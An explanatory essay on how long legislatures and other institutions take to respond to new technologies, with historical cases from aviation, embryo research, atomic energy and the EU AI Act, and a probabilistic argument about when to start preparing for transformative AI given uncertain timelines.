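# How long institutions take to respond to new technology, and when they should start on transformative AI

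## What is an institution's response time, and why does it matter for advanced AI?

An institution's response time is the number of years between when it first officially considers a new technology and when it settles on a position. Legislatures, churches, standards bodies and treaty organisations often take years to settle on one, and sometimes decades. Their slowness matters for artificial intelligence because forecasters disagree about when AI will change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Some think it could happen within a year or two, while others think it won't happen for many decades.

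An institution that needs six years to settle a position will be four years late if the technology arrives in two years, even if it starts now. If the technology arrives in thirty years, the institution could wait twenty-four years and still finish on time. Planning for the average, sixteen years, suggests that it can wait ten years, which is badly wrong in both cases. To decide when to start, the institution needs to know how likely the early arrival is and how long it will actually take to respond.

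An institution's measured response time depends on which events mark the start and end. First attention is the first recorded official act, such as a hearing, a commission, a study group or a request for a standard. A settled position is a decision the institution treats as binding or authoritative: a statute, a doctrinal document, a published standard or a treaty in force. Engagement is any deliberate start, from a study group to a binding decision. An institution can engage within weeks and with few resources, yet still be many years from a settled position.

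Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper about AI-driven robots, by contrast measures response time from a verified signal that the technology is having effects until an institution changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory review, or delivers funded help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The definitions above treat a formal review as only engagement, so the same parliament can look several years faster on Liu's measure. A settled position also does not take effect at once. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, and for one class of them only from August 2028.

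### What counts as transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed test, which a system could pass in any of several ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Or it could drive the transition directly, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

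Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by ability. AGI usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means one that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be the less restrictive term. A system that sped up a few important sciences but was poor at everything else might qualify.

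Defining AI by its effects makes the definition vague. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also notes that it is far from obvious what it would mean for particular advances to cause change on that scale. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares such thresholds to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can talk sensibly about walking into the cloud, but no single step on the way up takes them inside it. An institution may therefore find that nobody can name the year of arrival, even after it has passed.

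### How to read a timeline

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when such AI will arrive, and a careful one gives a probability for each year. In 2026, for example, Ord forecast the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gave it about a 10% chance of arriving within three years, 20% within five years, and 50% by 2038.

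Each of those figures is a cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by a given date. The median is the date at which that probability reaches 50 per cent, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates at which it reaches 10 and 90 per cent. Ord's median is 2038, so he thinks arrival is about as likely before then as after. His 80 per cent interval runs from his 10th percentile, three years out, to his 90th, a hundred years out, which leaves a one in five chance that the true date falls outside it.

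A single date leaves out nearly all of the uncertainty in a forecast. Ord reproduces the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then, and his median is 2030. He puts 28 per cent on the current American presidential term, 35 per cent on the next, 13 per cent on the one after that and 24 per cent on everything later. By his forecast, a government that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would probably be planning for the wrong period.

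### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told ASU News that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). He and others call this the pacing problem. Legislatures deadlock, agencies find their own rules hard to revise, and courts take years to decide a case. As a result, some technologies operate under rules that lawmakers wrote for something else, and others under no real rules at all. Marchant also described a gap unrelated to speed. Regulators have traditionally looked at safety and efficacy, while newer technologies also raise questions of privacy, autonomy and human enhancement, which fall outside that remit.

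Some of the delay comes before first attention. Liu calls this observational lag and gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving the goods while people still pick and pack them. Every worker still has a job, so employment statistics don't change, and officials who rely on those statistics have no reason to call a hearing. A response time counted from the first hearing omits this period and so understates the full delay.

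Slowness is not always a fault. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, regulators who wait avoid writing rules for inventions that fizzle out, and rules that are too strict or too loose because nobody yet understood the technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, goes further and defends doing less on principle. It argues that technological forecasts are unreliable, that early legislation invites capture by the regulated industry, and that judges can adapt old general rules case by case. This argument is good where a new technology does a familiar kind of harm, such as fraud by a new method, but weaker where the harm itself is new. It also doesn't help a standards body or a church, which has no judges to decide cases in the meantime.

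### The Collingridge dilemma

The second idea, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in a 1980 book, is about what people know and what they can still change at each stage of a technology's life. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow.

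A new technology has few users, and its effects appear only as firms deploy it and people rearrange their lives around it, so there is little evidence to learn from at first. Deployment provides that evidence, but it also creates owners, workers and customers who want the technology left alone and now have the means to resist intervention. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up.

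Experience since 1980 has made the dilemma less severe but has not removed it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, separates two conditions for managing a risk, knowledge and control. Pollution from combustion turned out to be manageable even when the machines were new, because chemists already understood the pollutants. With nuclear power and civil aviation, knowledge of rare accidents was poor, but a small number of competent operators could build in many layers of precaution. The hard cases lack both knowledge and control, and the article counts artificial intelligence among them because it is a loosely bounded set of capabilities whose risks depend on how people use them, so a rule can easily restrict the wrong thing.

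In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the same tension in AI policy as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, add that detailed rules for a fast-moving technology may lock early assumptions into law.

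An institution with a six-year response time that starts early, when little is known, will decide six years later, using whatever it has learned by then. Collingridge's first difficulty, that nobody knows enough yet, is therefore an objection to early binding rules but hardly applies to an early study group. His second, that control slips away, is an argument against starting late, especially for a slow institution. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was inescapable. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, which is largely about ways to keep options open and decisions easy to correct.

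### Lag and delay

People use "slow regulation" for two situations that cause opposite kinds of harm. In a regulatory lag, people start using the technology before there are rules for it. American aviation is a standard example. Congress passed its first law on the safety of civil flying in 1926, twenty-three years after the Wright brothers flew. In a regulatory delay, people can't use the technology until regulators approve it, and the wait harms those who would have used it.

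The mobile phone is the usual example of delay. According to Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, the head of the US Federal Communications Commission promised the public hand-held radio telephones in 1945 and said that licensing "won't be difficult". The government didn't allocate radio spectrum for cellular service until 1982, and took another seven years to hand out all the licences. The regulator did not cause the whole delay, because engineers also needed some of that time. The economist Jerry Hausman, cited in a Brookings article, estimated that the cellular delay cost consumers up to $50 billion in a single year. According to Hausman (1997), such delays arose because a telephone company had to apply to federal and state regulators before it could offer a new service, and its competitors had every incentive to object.

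AI is mostly a case of lag, because developers generally release models without asking a regulator first. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk-management measures were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some of them into law. When a technology needs permission, a slow institution delays its arrival, but a technology that needs none can arrive before the institution has finished responding.

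### Comparing two uncertain quantities

An institution that plans to finish its response by the median forecast date for a technology has an even chance of being late, because the technology is as likely to arrive before that date as after it. Suppose a church body thinks it needs about five years, and takes Ord's median of 2038 as its deadline. Counting from 2026, it has twelve years, so it could start in seven and finish in 2038. If it starts at once and finishes in five years instead, its chance of being late falls from one in two to one in five.

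Its own speed is uncertain too. Write *R* for the years the institution will take and *T* for the years until the technology arrives, both counted from the day it starts. The institution is late if *T* comes out smaller than *R*, and the chance of that is

P(late) = Σ P(*R* = *r*) × P(*T* ≤ *r*)

The chance that the technology arrives before the institution has responded is the average of the chances that it arrives within each possible response time, weighted by how likely that response time is. Ord's forecast gives a 10 per cent chance of arrival within three years, 20 per cent within five and 50 per cent within twelve. If the church body is equally likely to take three, five or twelve years to respond, the average is about 27 per cent. The middle estimate of five years alone gives 20 per cent. The average is higher because of the twelve-year case, in which a committee stalls or a vote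 fails, and past response times include many such delays.

The formula assumes that *R* and *T* do not affect each other, but a frightening accident could make an institution respond faster, or a treaty could slow the technology down. Ord's figures are also one person's judgement, and he is uncertain about them. In an interview with Rob Wiblin he kept the 2038 median but would not rule out arrival within nine months. The published summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists taking the point estimate and discarding the error bars as a common mistake. Other forecasters would give different values for *T*. The values for *R* have to come instead from records of how long institutions have taken in the past.

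## How is response time measured?

A measurement of an institution's response time can start when someone invents the technology, when the technology first does harm, or when an official body first takes it up. The measurement can end with a declaration, a law, the day the law takes effect, or the first serious attempt to enforce it. For aviation, almost every pair of start and end dates gives a different response time.

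### Where the clock starts and stops

The twenty-three years between the Wright brothers' first flight and the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 include years in which the federal government had little reason to think about rules for aeroplanes. Response time could instead be measured from first official attention, but several events could count as that. The United States began negotiating with Mexico and Canada over the regulation of air navigation in 1910, according to *An Historical Survey of International Air Law before the Second World War* (Sand, de Sousa Freitas and Pratt). Congress set up a research committee for aeronautics in 1915. In 1920 that committee drafted a law for a federal bureau to regulate commercial flying, and President Wilson recommended the plan to Congress that December (National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, 1921).

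Congress then failed to pass several aviation bills, although industry leaders were asking for federal rules. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, blames "a mixture of indifference, ego, suspicion, and ineptness". Coolidge's board of inquiry, led by the banker Dwight Morrow, first met in September 1925. The board reported in just over a month, and the Air Commerce Act became law within eight months of that first meeting. Anyone who measured from the Morrow Board would conclude that Washington responded to aviation in less than a year.

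The end of the response is just as hard to fix. According to the FAA, today's American aviation regulator, the new Aeronautics Branch issued its first regulations on 31 December 1926 and took no enforcement action before 22 March 1927, so that pilots could learn the rules. For some time after that, it largely ignored violations. In the fiscal year 1928, 54 per cent of violators received no penalty, and the branch had no separate enforcement section until late 1928. Congress replaced the arrangement in 1938 with an independent agency, which also controlled fares and routes, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Government Role in Civil Aviation* describes. Subtracting calendar years gives these response times:

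| Clock starts | Act signed, 1926 | Enforcement section, 1928 | Independent agency, 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, 1903 | 23 | 25 | 35 |
| Talks with Mexico and Canada, 1910 | 16 | 18 | 28 |
| Research committee, 1915 | 11 | 13 | 23 |
| Plan for a federal regulator, 1920 | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| Morrow Board, 1925 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Britain is usually the faster country in this comparison, because its Air Navigation Act dates from December 1920, seventeen years after the Wrights' first flight. But Parliament had already passed an Aerial Navigation Act in June 1911. The MP William Joynson-Hicks told the Commons on 17 February 1919 that the Acts of 1911 and 1913 merely let a minister close certain areas to aircraft, and that nobody had needed a licence to fly before the war (Hansard 1919). The government was asking for a general power to make regulations. It issued the first general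 rules on 30 April 1919, according to the RAF Museum's *British Civil Aviation in 1919*, and civil flying resumed the next day. Britain therefore took eight, sixteen or seventeen years to respond, depending on which of the three measures counts as the response.

The 1919 debate also shows how a technology can move from lag to delay. Before the war, people flew without asking permission. In February 1919 the air minister, General Seely, told the Commons that he could not permit any civilian flying without new legislation. Companies were waiting for the rules, which gave the government a strong reason to finish them quickly.

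The date of first harm is even less certain. American flying exhibitions had frequent accidents from about 1910, but no single one is an obvious starting point. Harm from balloons goes back much further. In 1822 the New York Supreme Court held a balloonist liable after he made a forced landing on someone's land and the crowds he attracted damaged it. The court could use the ordinary law of trespass, so the first harm did not require a new statute.

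It is also unclear whose response to count. The town of Kissimmee, Florida, passed an air traffic ordinance in 1908. DeLuca, in *Airborne Pioneers*, calls Connecticut's law of 8 June 1911 the world's first aviation law, but the British Act was six days older. If balloons count as aviation, regulation goes back at least to April 1784, when a Paris police official was requiring permits for flights, about a year after the first balloon went up.

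Which two dates to measure between depends on the question. For a citizen who wants to know how long people lived with aeroplanes and no national rules, it makes sense to count from invention. An institution planning its own work needs the time from first attention to a settled position, which is the *R* in the formula for being late. Britain and the United States were both discussing air navigation with other governments by 1910, and Britain took part in a conference in Paris that year which drafted rules on registering aircraft. Counting from 1910, Britain took ten years to pass a general statute and the United States took sixteen. The American figure is less certain, because talks between diplomats did not mean that Congress was paying attention.

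### The 2013 notes on regulatory lag

A set of informal notes on regulatory lag from June 2013 attempts to estimate how fast Western governments respond to new technology, with AI in mind. For each technology, the notes measure the time between when it became practical and when lawmakers reacted, relying mainly on press reports and law articles.

Computer hacking had the longest response time of the finished cases. It grew out of "phreaking", in which enthusiasts manipulated the telephone network, often to make free calls. People discovered in the mid-1960s that they could do this with a tone generator called a blue box, and Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak were selling the boxes in 1971. Congress passed its main computer crime statutes in the mid-1980s, about twenty years after the discovery and fifteen after the sales. Police rarely enforced them until Operation Sundevil, a Secret Service investigation,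 led to raids in 1990. The notes put the gap at "decades", which is right for the time from discovery to enforcement but slightly too long for the time from discovery to the statutes.

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, became possible in 1998 and grew quickly from 2005. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged, and the Dow Jones index was at one point down 9.16 per cent. That day's events made the practice front-page news, according to *High-Frequency Trading* (Korsmo 2014). By June 2013 Congress had passed no law on it, so the response had already taken fifteen, eight or three years, depending on whether the count starts in 1998, 2005 or 2010.

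The same case also contains a very fast response. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had asked for comments on high-frequency trading in January 2010, before the crash. The existing rules halted the market only after a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, so they did not apply on 6 May. On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the SEC published new rules that stopped trading in a single large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The notes do not count this as a response, because it did little about high-frequency trading itself, and they predict no significant regulation for years. But the SEC had proposed a broader rule on the reliability of trading systems in March 2013, three months before the date of the notes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Regulation Ahead* (2013). Whether the response was slow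 depends largely on what one thinks the regulators should have been trying to do.

Several self-driving cars completed a US military research agency's desert race in 2005, and Nevada passed the first law on such vehicles in 2011, at Google's urging. Six years is quick, but the early state laws mostly didn't settle who pays after a crash, which was the hardest legal question.

From these cases the author concluded that political systems respond on the scale of political cycles, and that advanced AI could develop for five years or more without meaningful political control. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The response to hacking took several presidential terms, the high-frequency trading case had no end date, and the Nevada law was a partial answer, so "political cycles" is a rough impression from a few cases rather than a measurement. The warning about AI needs much less evidence,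 since it holds as long as responses often take more than five years.

A 1979 study of car insurance found that price changes took 11 months in states without price regulation and 21 months in states with it. This is the only precise figure from academic research in the notes, and it measures how much longer firms took to change prices under existing rules. The notes' author wanted to know how long lawmakers take to write new rules, and complained that almost all the research was like this study, on heavily regulated industries such as insurance and utilities, and that few people had compiled data on the gap between an invention and its regulation.

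### How a list of cases misleads

With so little data, most estimates rest on a handful of remembered cases, which differ from typical ones partly because they are famous. Most people who write about slow regulation know about the American aviation gap of 1903 to 1926, but few know about the French circular of March 1909 that imposed customs duties on balloons from abroad. Sand and colleagues list fourteen governments, from Connecticut to Serbia, that issued aviation decrees between 1910 and 1914. Many of those decrees were narrow, but institutions look much faster in a sample that includes them than in one based on the 1926 American Act alone. Long struggles and disasters are probably more likely to become famous, which would make institutions look slower than they are.

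People also choose comparisons that suit their conclusion, sometimes without noticing. A writer who thinks governments are hopeless can accurately cite twenty-three years for American aviation, and one who thinks they cope well can accurately cite five weeks for the trading halts. Researchers can avoid dropping inconvenient cases or shifting their dates by setting the rules for choosing cases and dates before looking at the durations. For example, they might take every technology on which one legislature opened an inquiry between 1950 and 2000, and use the same kind of start and end event for each.

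A third bias comes from leaving out technologies that an institution is still considering, because those cases have no end date yet. They include most of the slowest responses, so dropping them makes institutions look faster than they are. Statisticians call such cases censored. Medical researchers often deal with them, because some patients are still alive when a trial ends.

### Counting the unfinished cases

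The standard method for censored data is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. At each date when a case finishes, it takes the share of open cases that survived that date, and multiplies these shares together:

S(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d* / *n*), over every finishing time up to *t*

Here S(*t*) is the estimated share of cases still unsettled after *t* years, *n* is the number still open just before a finishing time, and *d* is the number that finish then.

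Suppose an institution has taken up ten technologies. These ten cases are invented, to show the arithmetic. Seven reached a settled position, after 2, 4, 8, 9, 12, 17 and 23 years. Three are unfinished, and have been open for 6, 12 and 30 years so far. The median of the seven finished cases is the fourth in order, 9 years. The full calculation runs as follows:

| Years since first attention | Open just before | Settled | Unfinished at this age | Share still unsettled |
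|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.80 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 × 6/7 = 0.69 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 × 5/6 = 0.57 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 × 4/5 = 0.46 |
| 17 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.46 × 2/3 = 0.30 |
| 23 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 × 1/2 = 0.15 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |

The case that has been open for six years counts in the first two rows because it was still open at two years and at four. What happens to it after six years is unknown, so it then leaves the count without lowering the share. One case settled at twelve years, and another has been open for twelve years. By convention, the open case still counts in the twelve-year row, so *n* is five.

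The median response time is the first time at which the share of cases still unsettled falls to half or below. That share is 57 per cent after 9 years and 46 per cent after 12, so the median is 12 years, three years longer than the estimate from finished cases alone. Treating the unfinished cases as if they had all ended today gives a median of 10.5 years, which is still too low because those cases can only get longer.

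The difference is larger among the slow cases, which matter most to an institution worried about being late. One of the seven finished cases, or 14 per cent, took longer than seventeen years, while the Kaplan-Meier estimate of that share is 30 per cent. In the table, half the cases still open after six years stay open until the seventeenth, so a committee six years into its work can expect to need about eleven more.

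Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the usual approximation puts the 95 per cent interval for the median at roughly 8 to 23 years. The method also assumes that unfinished cases will settle at the same rate as others that reached the same age. This assumption fails if the institution has quietly given up, as with the Paris conference of 1910, which adjourned and never met again as planned. Counting an abandoned effort as unfinished makes the estimated response time too short.

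### Have response times shortened?

One reader of the 2013 notes doubted that rules for consumer drones would take twenty years, arguing that the world moves faster than it did in the Wright brothers' day. The author replied that the answer depended on the start date, and preferred to count from the first major military use of drones, or from the year when a civilian could cheaply buy one capable of an assassination.

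A list of finished cases will show a speed-up even if nothing has changed. Suppose that in every period a third of technologies take five years to settle, a third take ten and a third take twenty. Of the technologies first considered in 1995, all three kinds have finished by 2026, with an average of 11.7 years. Of those first considered in 2015, only the five-year and ten-year cases have finished, with an average of 7.5 years. Response times appear to have fallen by about a third, but only because the twenty-year cases from 2015 are still open. A fair test would compare the share that settled within ten years of first being considered, which is two-thirds for both groups.

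The historical cases do not show a clear trend. The SEC took five weeks to respond in 2010, but agencies could also move quickly in 1926, when the Aeronautics Branch wrote the first federal air regulations about seven months after Congress gave it the power. Both agencies already had the authority they needed, and the long wait in aviation was for Congress to grant it. If responses have become faster, one likely reason is that more agencies now have standing powers to act. Those powers would do little to speed up the response to a technology outside every agency's remit.

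### Tables of typical lags

Readers cannot check a table that lists one lag for each technology without dates or sources. An entry of "aviation, 23 years" could equally have been 6, 16 or 35 with different start and end events, and readers cannot tell whether the compiler used the same kinds of events for the next technology. Such a table rarely shows how its compiler chose the cases or what happened to the unfinished ones, so its average may have all the biases described above. Even careful historians make mistakes about which law came first, as they did with Connecticut's and Britain's, which were six days apart. A reader could correct that mistake only because both laws have dates.

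A usable entry lists the institution, the starting and ending events with their dates, a source for each event, and whether the case is finished. Britain's entry for aviation would start with the Paris conference of 1910 and end with the Air Navigation Act of 23 December 1920. It would be marked as finished, with a response time of ten years.

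## How long do legislatures take?

Congress put atomic energy under a new commission ten months after President Truman asked it to. In 1974 it ordered a study of how private companies handle personal data, and it has yet to pass a general law on the subject. The table gives these and ten other cases. The time for each case runs from first attention (a commission, hearing, strategy paper or bill) to the statute's signature or royal assent. The last column gives the month when the main duties first applied, or will first apply, to anyone.

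| Subject | First attention | Statute | Years | Main duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, atomic energy | Truman's message, October 1945 | August 1946 | 0.8 | January 1947 |
| California, frontier AI | First bill, September 2023 | September 2025 | 2.0 | January 2026 |
| US, children's data online | First bill, May 1996 | October 1998 | 2.4 | April 2000 |
| Britain, commercial surrogacy | Warnock inquiry, July 1982 | July 1985 | 3.0 | July 1985 |
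| EU, artificial intelligence | Strategy paper, April 2018 | June 2024 | 6.1 | December 2027 |
| US, intimate deepfakes | First deepfake bill, December 2018 | May 2025 | 6.4 | May 2026 |
| West Germany, embryo research | Benda commission, 1984 | December 1990 | about 6.5 | January 1991 |
| Britain, embryo research | Warnock inquiry, July 1982 | November 1990 | 8.3 | August 1991 |
| US, computer crime | Senate committee study, June 1976 | October 1984 | 8.3 | October 1984 |
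| US, genetic discrimination | First bills, November 1995 | May 2008 | 12.5 | November 2009 |
| US, frontier AI | Senate hearing, May 2023 | none by December 2026 | 3.6 so far | |
| US, commercial data privacy | Study commission, December 1974 | none by December 2026 | 51.9 so far | |

The ten finished cases took a median of a little over six years. Including the two unfinished cases with the Kaplan-Meier method barely changes the median, which becomes 6.4 years, but it raises the estimated share of cases that take more than ten years from one in ten to about one in five.

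The twelve cases are a small sample and not a random one. They come mostly from English-speaking places with good public records, and nearly all ended in a statute, so the table leaves out technologies that a legislature examined and dropped. Some starting dates are also debatable. For example, the privacy count would be 26 years instead of 52 if it started in May 2000, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, asked Congress for a law on websites.

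### Britain and the human embryo

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham on 25 July 1978. IVF fertilises eggs outside the body and often produces more embryos than a doctor can safely transfer, and scientists wanted to study the rest. No British statute covered these embryos. The government appointed a committee of inquiry, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, in July 1982, four years after the birth.

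The committee's sixteen members, who included doctors, lawyers and a theologian, reported in July 1984. They recommended that Parliament allow research on embryos for up to fourteen days after fertilisation, make later research a crime, and create an authority to license clinics and laboratories. Three members dissented and opposed all embryo research.

Many MPs agreed with the three. Enoch Powell introduced a private member's bill to outlaw the research, and on 15 February 1985 the Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66. But private members' bills get only a few Fridays a year, and Powell's opponents kept talking until the time ran out. With a little more time, the bill might well have become law three years after the inquiry opened, and its rule on research would have been close to the opposite of the one Parliament eventually passed.

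Researchers used the delay well. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which inspected clinics along the lines Warnock had proposed but had no legal power over them. Scientists, patients and sympathetic MPs founded a campaign group called Progress, which argued that embryo research would help families with inherited diseases. Ministers avoided taking a side. They consulted in 1986, and their white paper of November 1987 offered Parliament two alternative clauses, one banning research and one permitting it.

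The bill reached the House of Lords in November 1989. The following April, days before the decisive Commons vote, a London team reported the first pregnancies from embryos it had tested to avoid inherited disease. MPs voted to allow embryo research by 364 to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act received royal assent on 1 November 1990, and the new authority began licensing in August 1991.

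Warnock's committee took only two of the eight years. Ministers spent most of the other six waiting for opinion to settle, and it changed a great deal in that time.

### The Atomic Energy Act

Truman sent his message to Congress on 3 October 1945, eight weeks after Hiroshima. Congress received a bill the same day, because War Department lawyers had begun drafting one before the public knew about the bomb. The ten months in the table therefore leave out some secret preparation.

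The War Department's bill, known as May–Johnson after its sponsors, proposed a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit, and heavy penalties for security breaches. The House Military Affairs Committee at first gave it a single day of hearings. Scientists who had built the bomb objected to military control and to the secrecy, and quickly organised, travelling to Washington to brief politicians and reporters. The Senate responded by creating a special committee before the end of October, under Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut. In December, McMahon introduced a rival bill proposing a full-time, all-civilian commission.

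In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and arguing for openness became much harder. The Senate committee gave the armed forces a formal liaison role with the proposed Atomic Energy Commission and tightened the rules on information. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July, by 265 votes to 79. Truman signed it on 1 August, and the commission took over from the army at the start of 1947.

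### Why some laws take ten months and others take years

The consequences of having no law probably explain the gap between these two cases better than organised opposition does, since the scientists fought the War Department hard and still had a law within the year. The government already owned the bomb, and the army was running the project on wartime powers that everyone expected to lapse, so both sides needed a statute and disagreed only about its contents. Embryo research, by contrast, was lawful and could continue under voluntary licensing for as long as Parliament did nothing, which suited researchers and caused ministers little trouble.

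A crisis can make Parliament act faster, as it did on surrogacy. In January 1985 a British woman, Kim Cotton, gave birth to a baby for another couple, through an agency that paid her £6,500. The newspapers were outraged, and almost no one in Parliament wanted to defend commercial agencies. By July Parliament had banned them. Legislation on embryo research, which the Warnock committee had covered in the same report as surrogacy, took more than five years longer.

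A commission provides a text and some common vocabulary, but in these cases it did little to speed up legislation. West Germany's commission on IVF and genetics, under the former constitutional judge Ernst Benda, reported in 1985, and the statute followed five years later. Germany's law, which bans research that harms embryos, is dated only six weeks after Britain's, which permits it.

Having an existing agency helps more. The FTC had been studying how websites collected information from children, and in June 1998 it told Congress that self-regulation was failing. Congress passed a children's online privacy law that October. It did not have to create a regulator, since the FTC could write and enforce the rules. The law was also part of a spending bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government running, as was the 1984 computer crime law.

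Without such a vehicle, even a popular bill can wait for years. The Senate passed a ban on genetic discrimination by insurers and employers by 95 votes to none in 2003, and by 98 to none in 2005. Employers' groups opposed it, and House leaders never brought it to a vote. After control of the House changed in 2007, the House passed the bill by 420 to 3, but a single senator, Tom Coburn, then held it up for most of another year. The bill took more than four years to become law after its first unanimous vote, so little of the delay came from having to persuade legislators that it was right.

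General privacy law has faced that kind of opposition, as well as substantive disputes over whether a federal law should override stronger state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. In 2022 a House committee approved a privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor, partly because Californian politicians did not want it to override their state's law.

### The EU AI Act: enacted and in effect

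The EU's AI Act has an especially long gap between passage and application. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its first AI strategy in April 2018, a white paper in February 2020 and the proposed Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each settled on their own version, then negotiated a common text and agreed on it in December 2023.

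| Step | Date | Years since the first strategy |
|---|---|---|
| First AI strategy | April 2018 | 0 |
| White paper | February 2020 | 1.8 |
| Proposal | April 2021 | 3.0 |
| Act signed | June 2024 | 6.1 |
| Bans on certain uses apply | February 2025 | 6.8 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 7.3 |
| Most high-risk duties, original date | August 2026 | 8.3 |
| Most high-risk duties, amended date | December 2027 | 9.6 |
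| High-risk AI inside regulated products, amended date | August 2028 | 10.3 |

The EU's AI Act was signed in June 2024, but the duties it places on companies selling high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready, and the 2026 amendments delayed them by sixteen months. An institution that takes six years to legislate may therefore need almost ten before its central rules bind anyone.

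The schedule does put the most urgent parts first. Bans on practices such as social scoring applied within eight months of signature, and the duties on general-purpose models within fourteen. The 2021 proposal barely mentioned these models, which can do many different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, halfway through the negotiations, and legislators then added a chapter on general-purpose models. If they had finished the Act in 2022, it would not have included that chapter.

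The other cases in the table had shorter gaps. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, gave American platforms a year to set up a process for removing intimate deepfakes, though its criminal penalties for publishing them applied at once. A separate bill to let victims sue passed the Senate on 13 January 2026, and that was still its latest step in June, according to a tracker of federal AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026).

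### Congress and the states on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American laws usually identify them by the computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

California's first bill on the safety of advanced AI models dates from September 2023. A year later the governor vetoed a much stronger one, after AI companies and investors had campaigned against it, and then asked a group of academics for advice. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York followed in December. Illinois became the third state on 6 July 2026, just over nine months after California, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law modelled on the other two. At the signing, he said Congress ought to be doing the same but had "so far been unwilling"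 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

States have advantages that Congress lacks. One party often controls both chambers and the governorship, sessions have firm deadlines, and a state can copy its neighbour's text. But they have also passed the easier laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies were already doing had become law. The California, New York and Illinois statutes still differ in detail. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the other two give them 72 hours.

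Much of the debate in Congress has been about whether to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Eleven months later two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft with safety duties much like those in the state laws and a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), that bar would probably affect the three states' frontier laws most.

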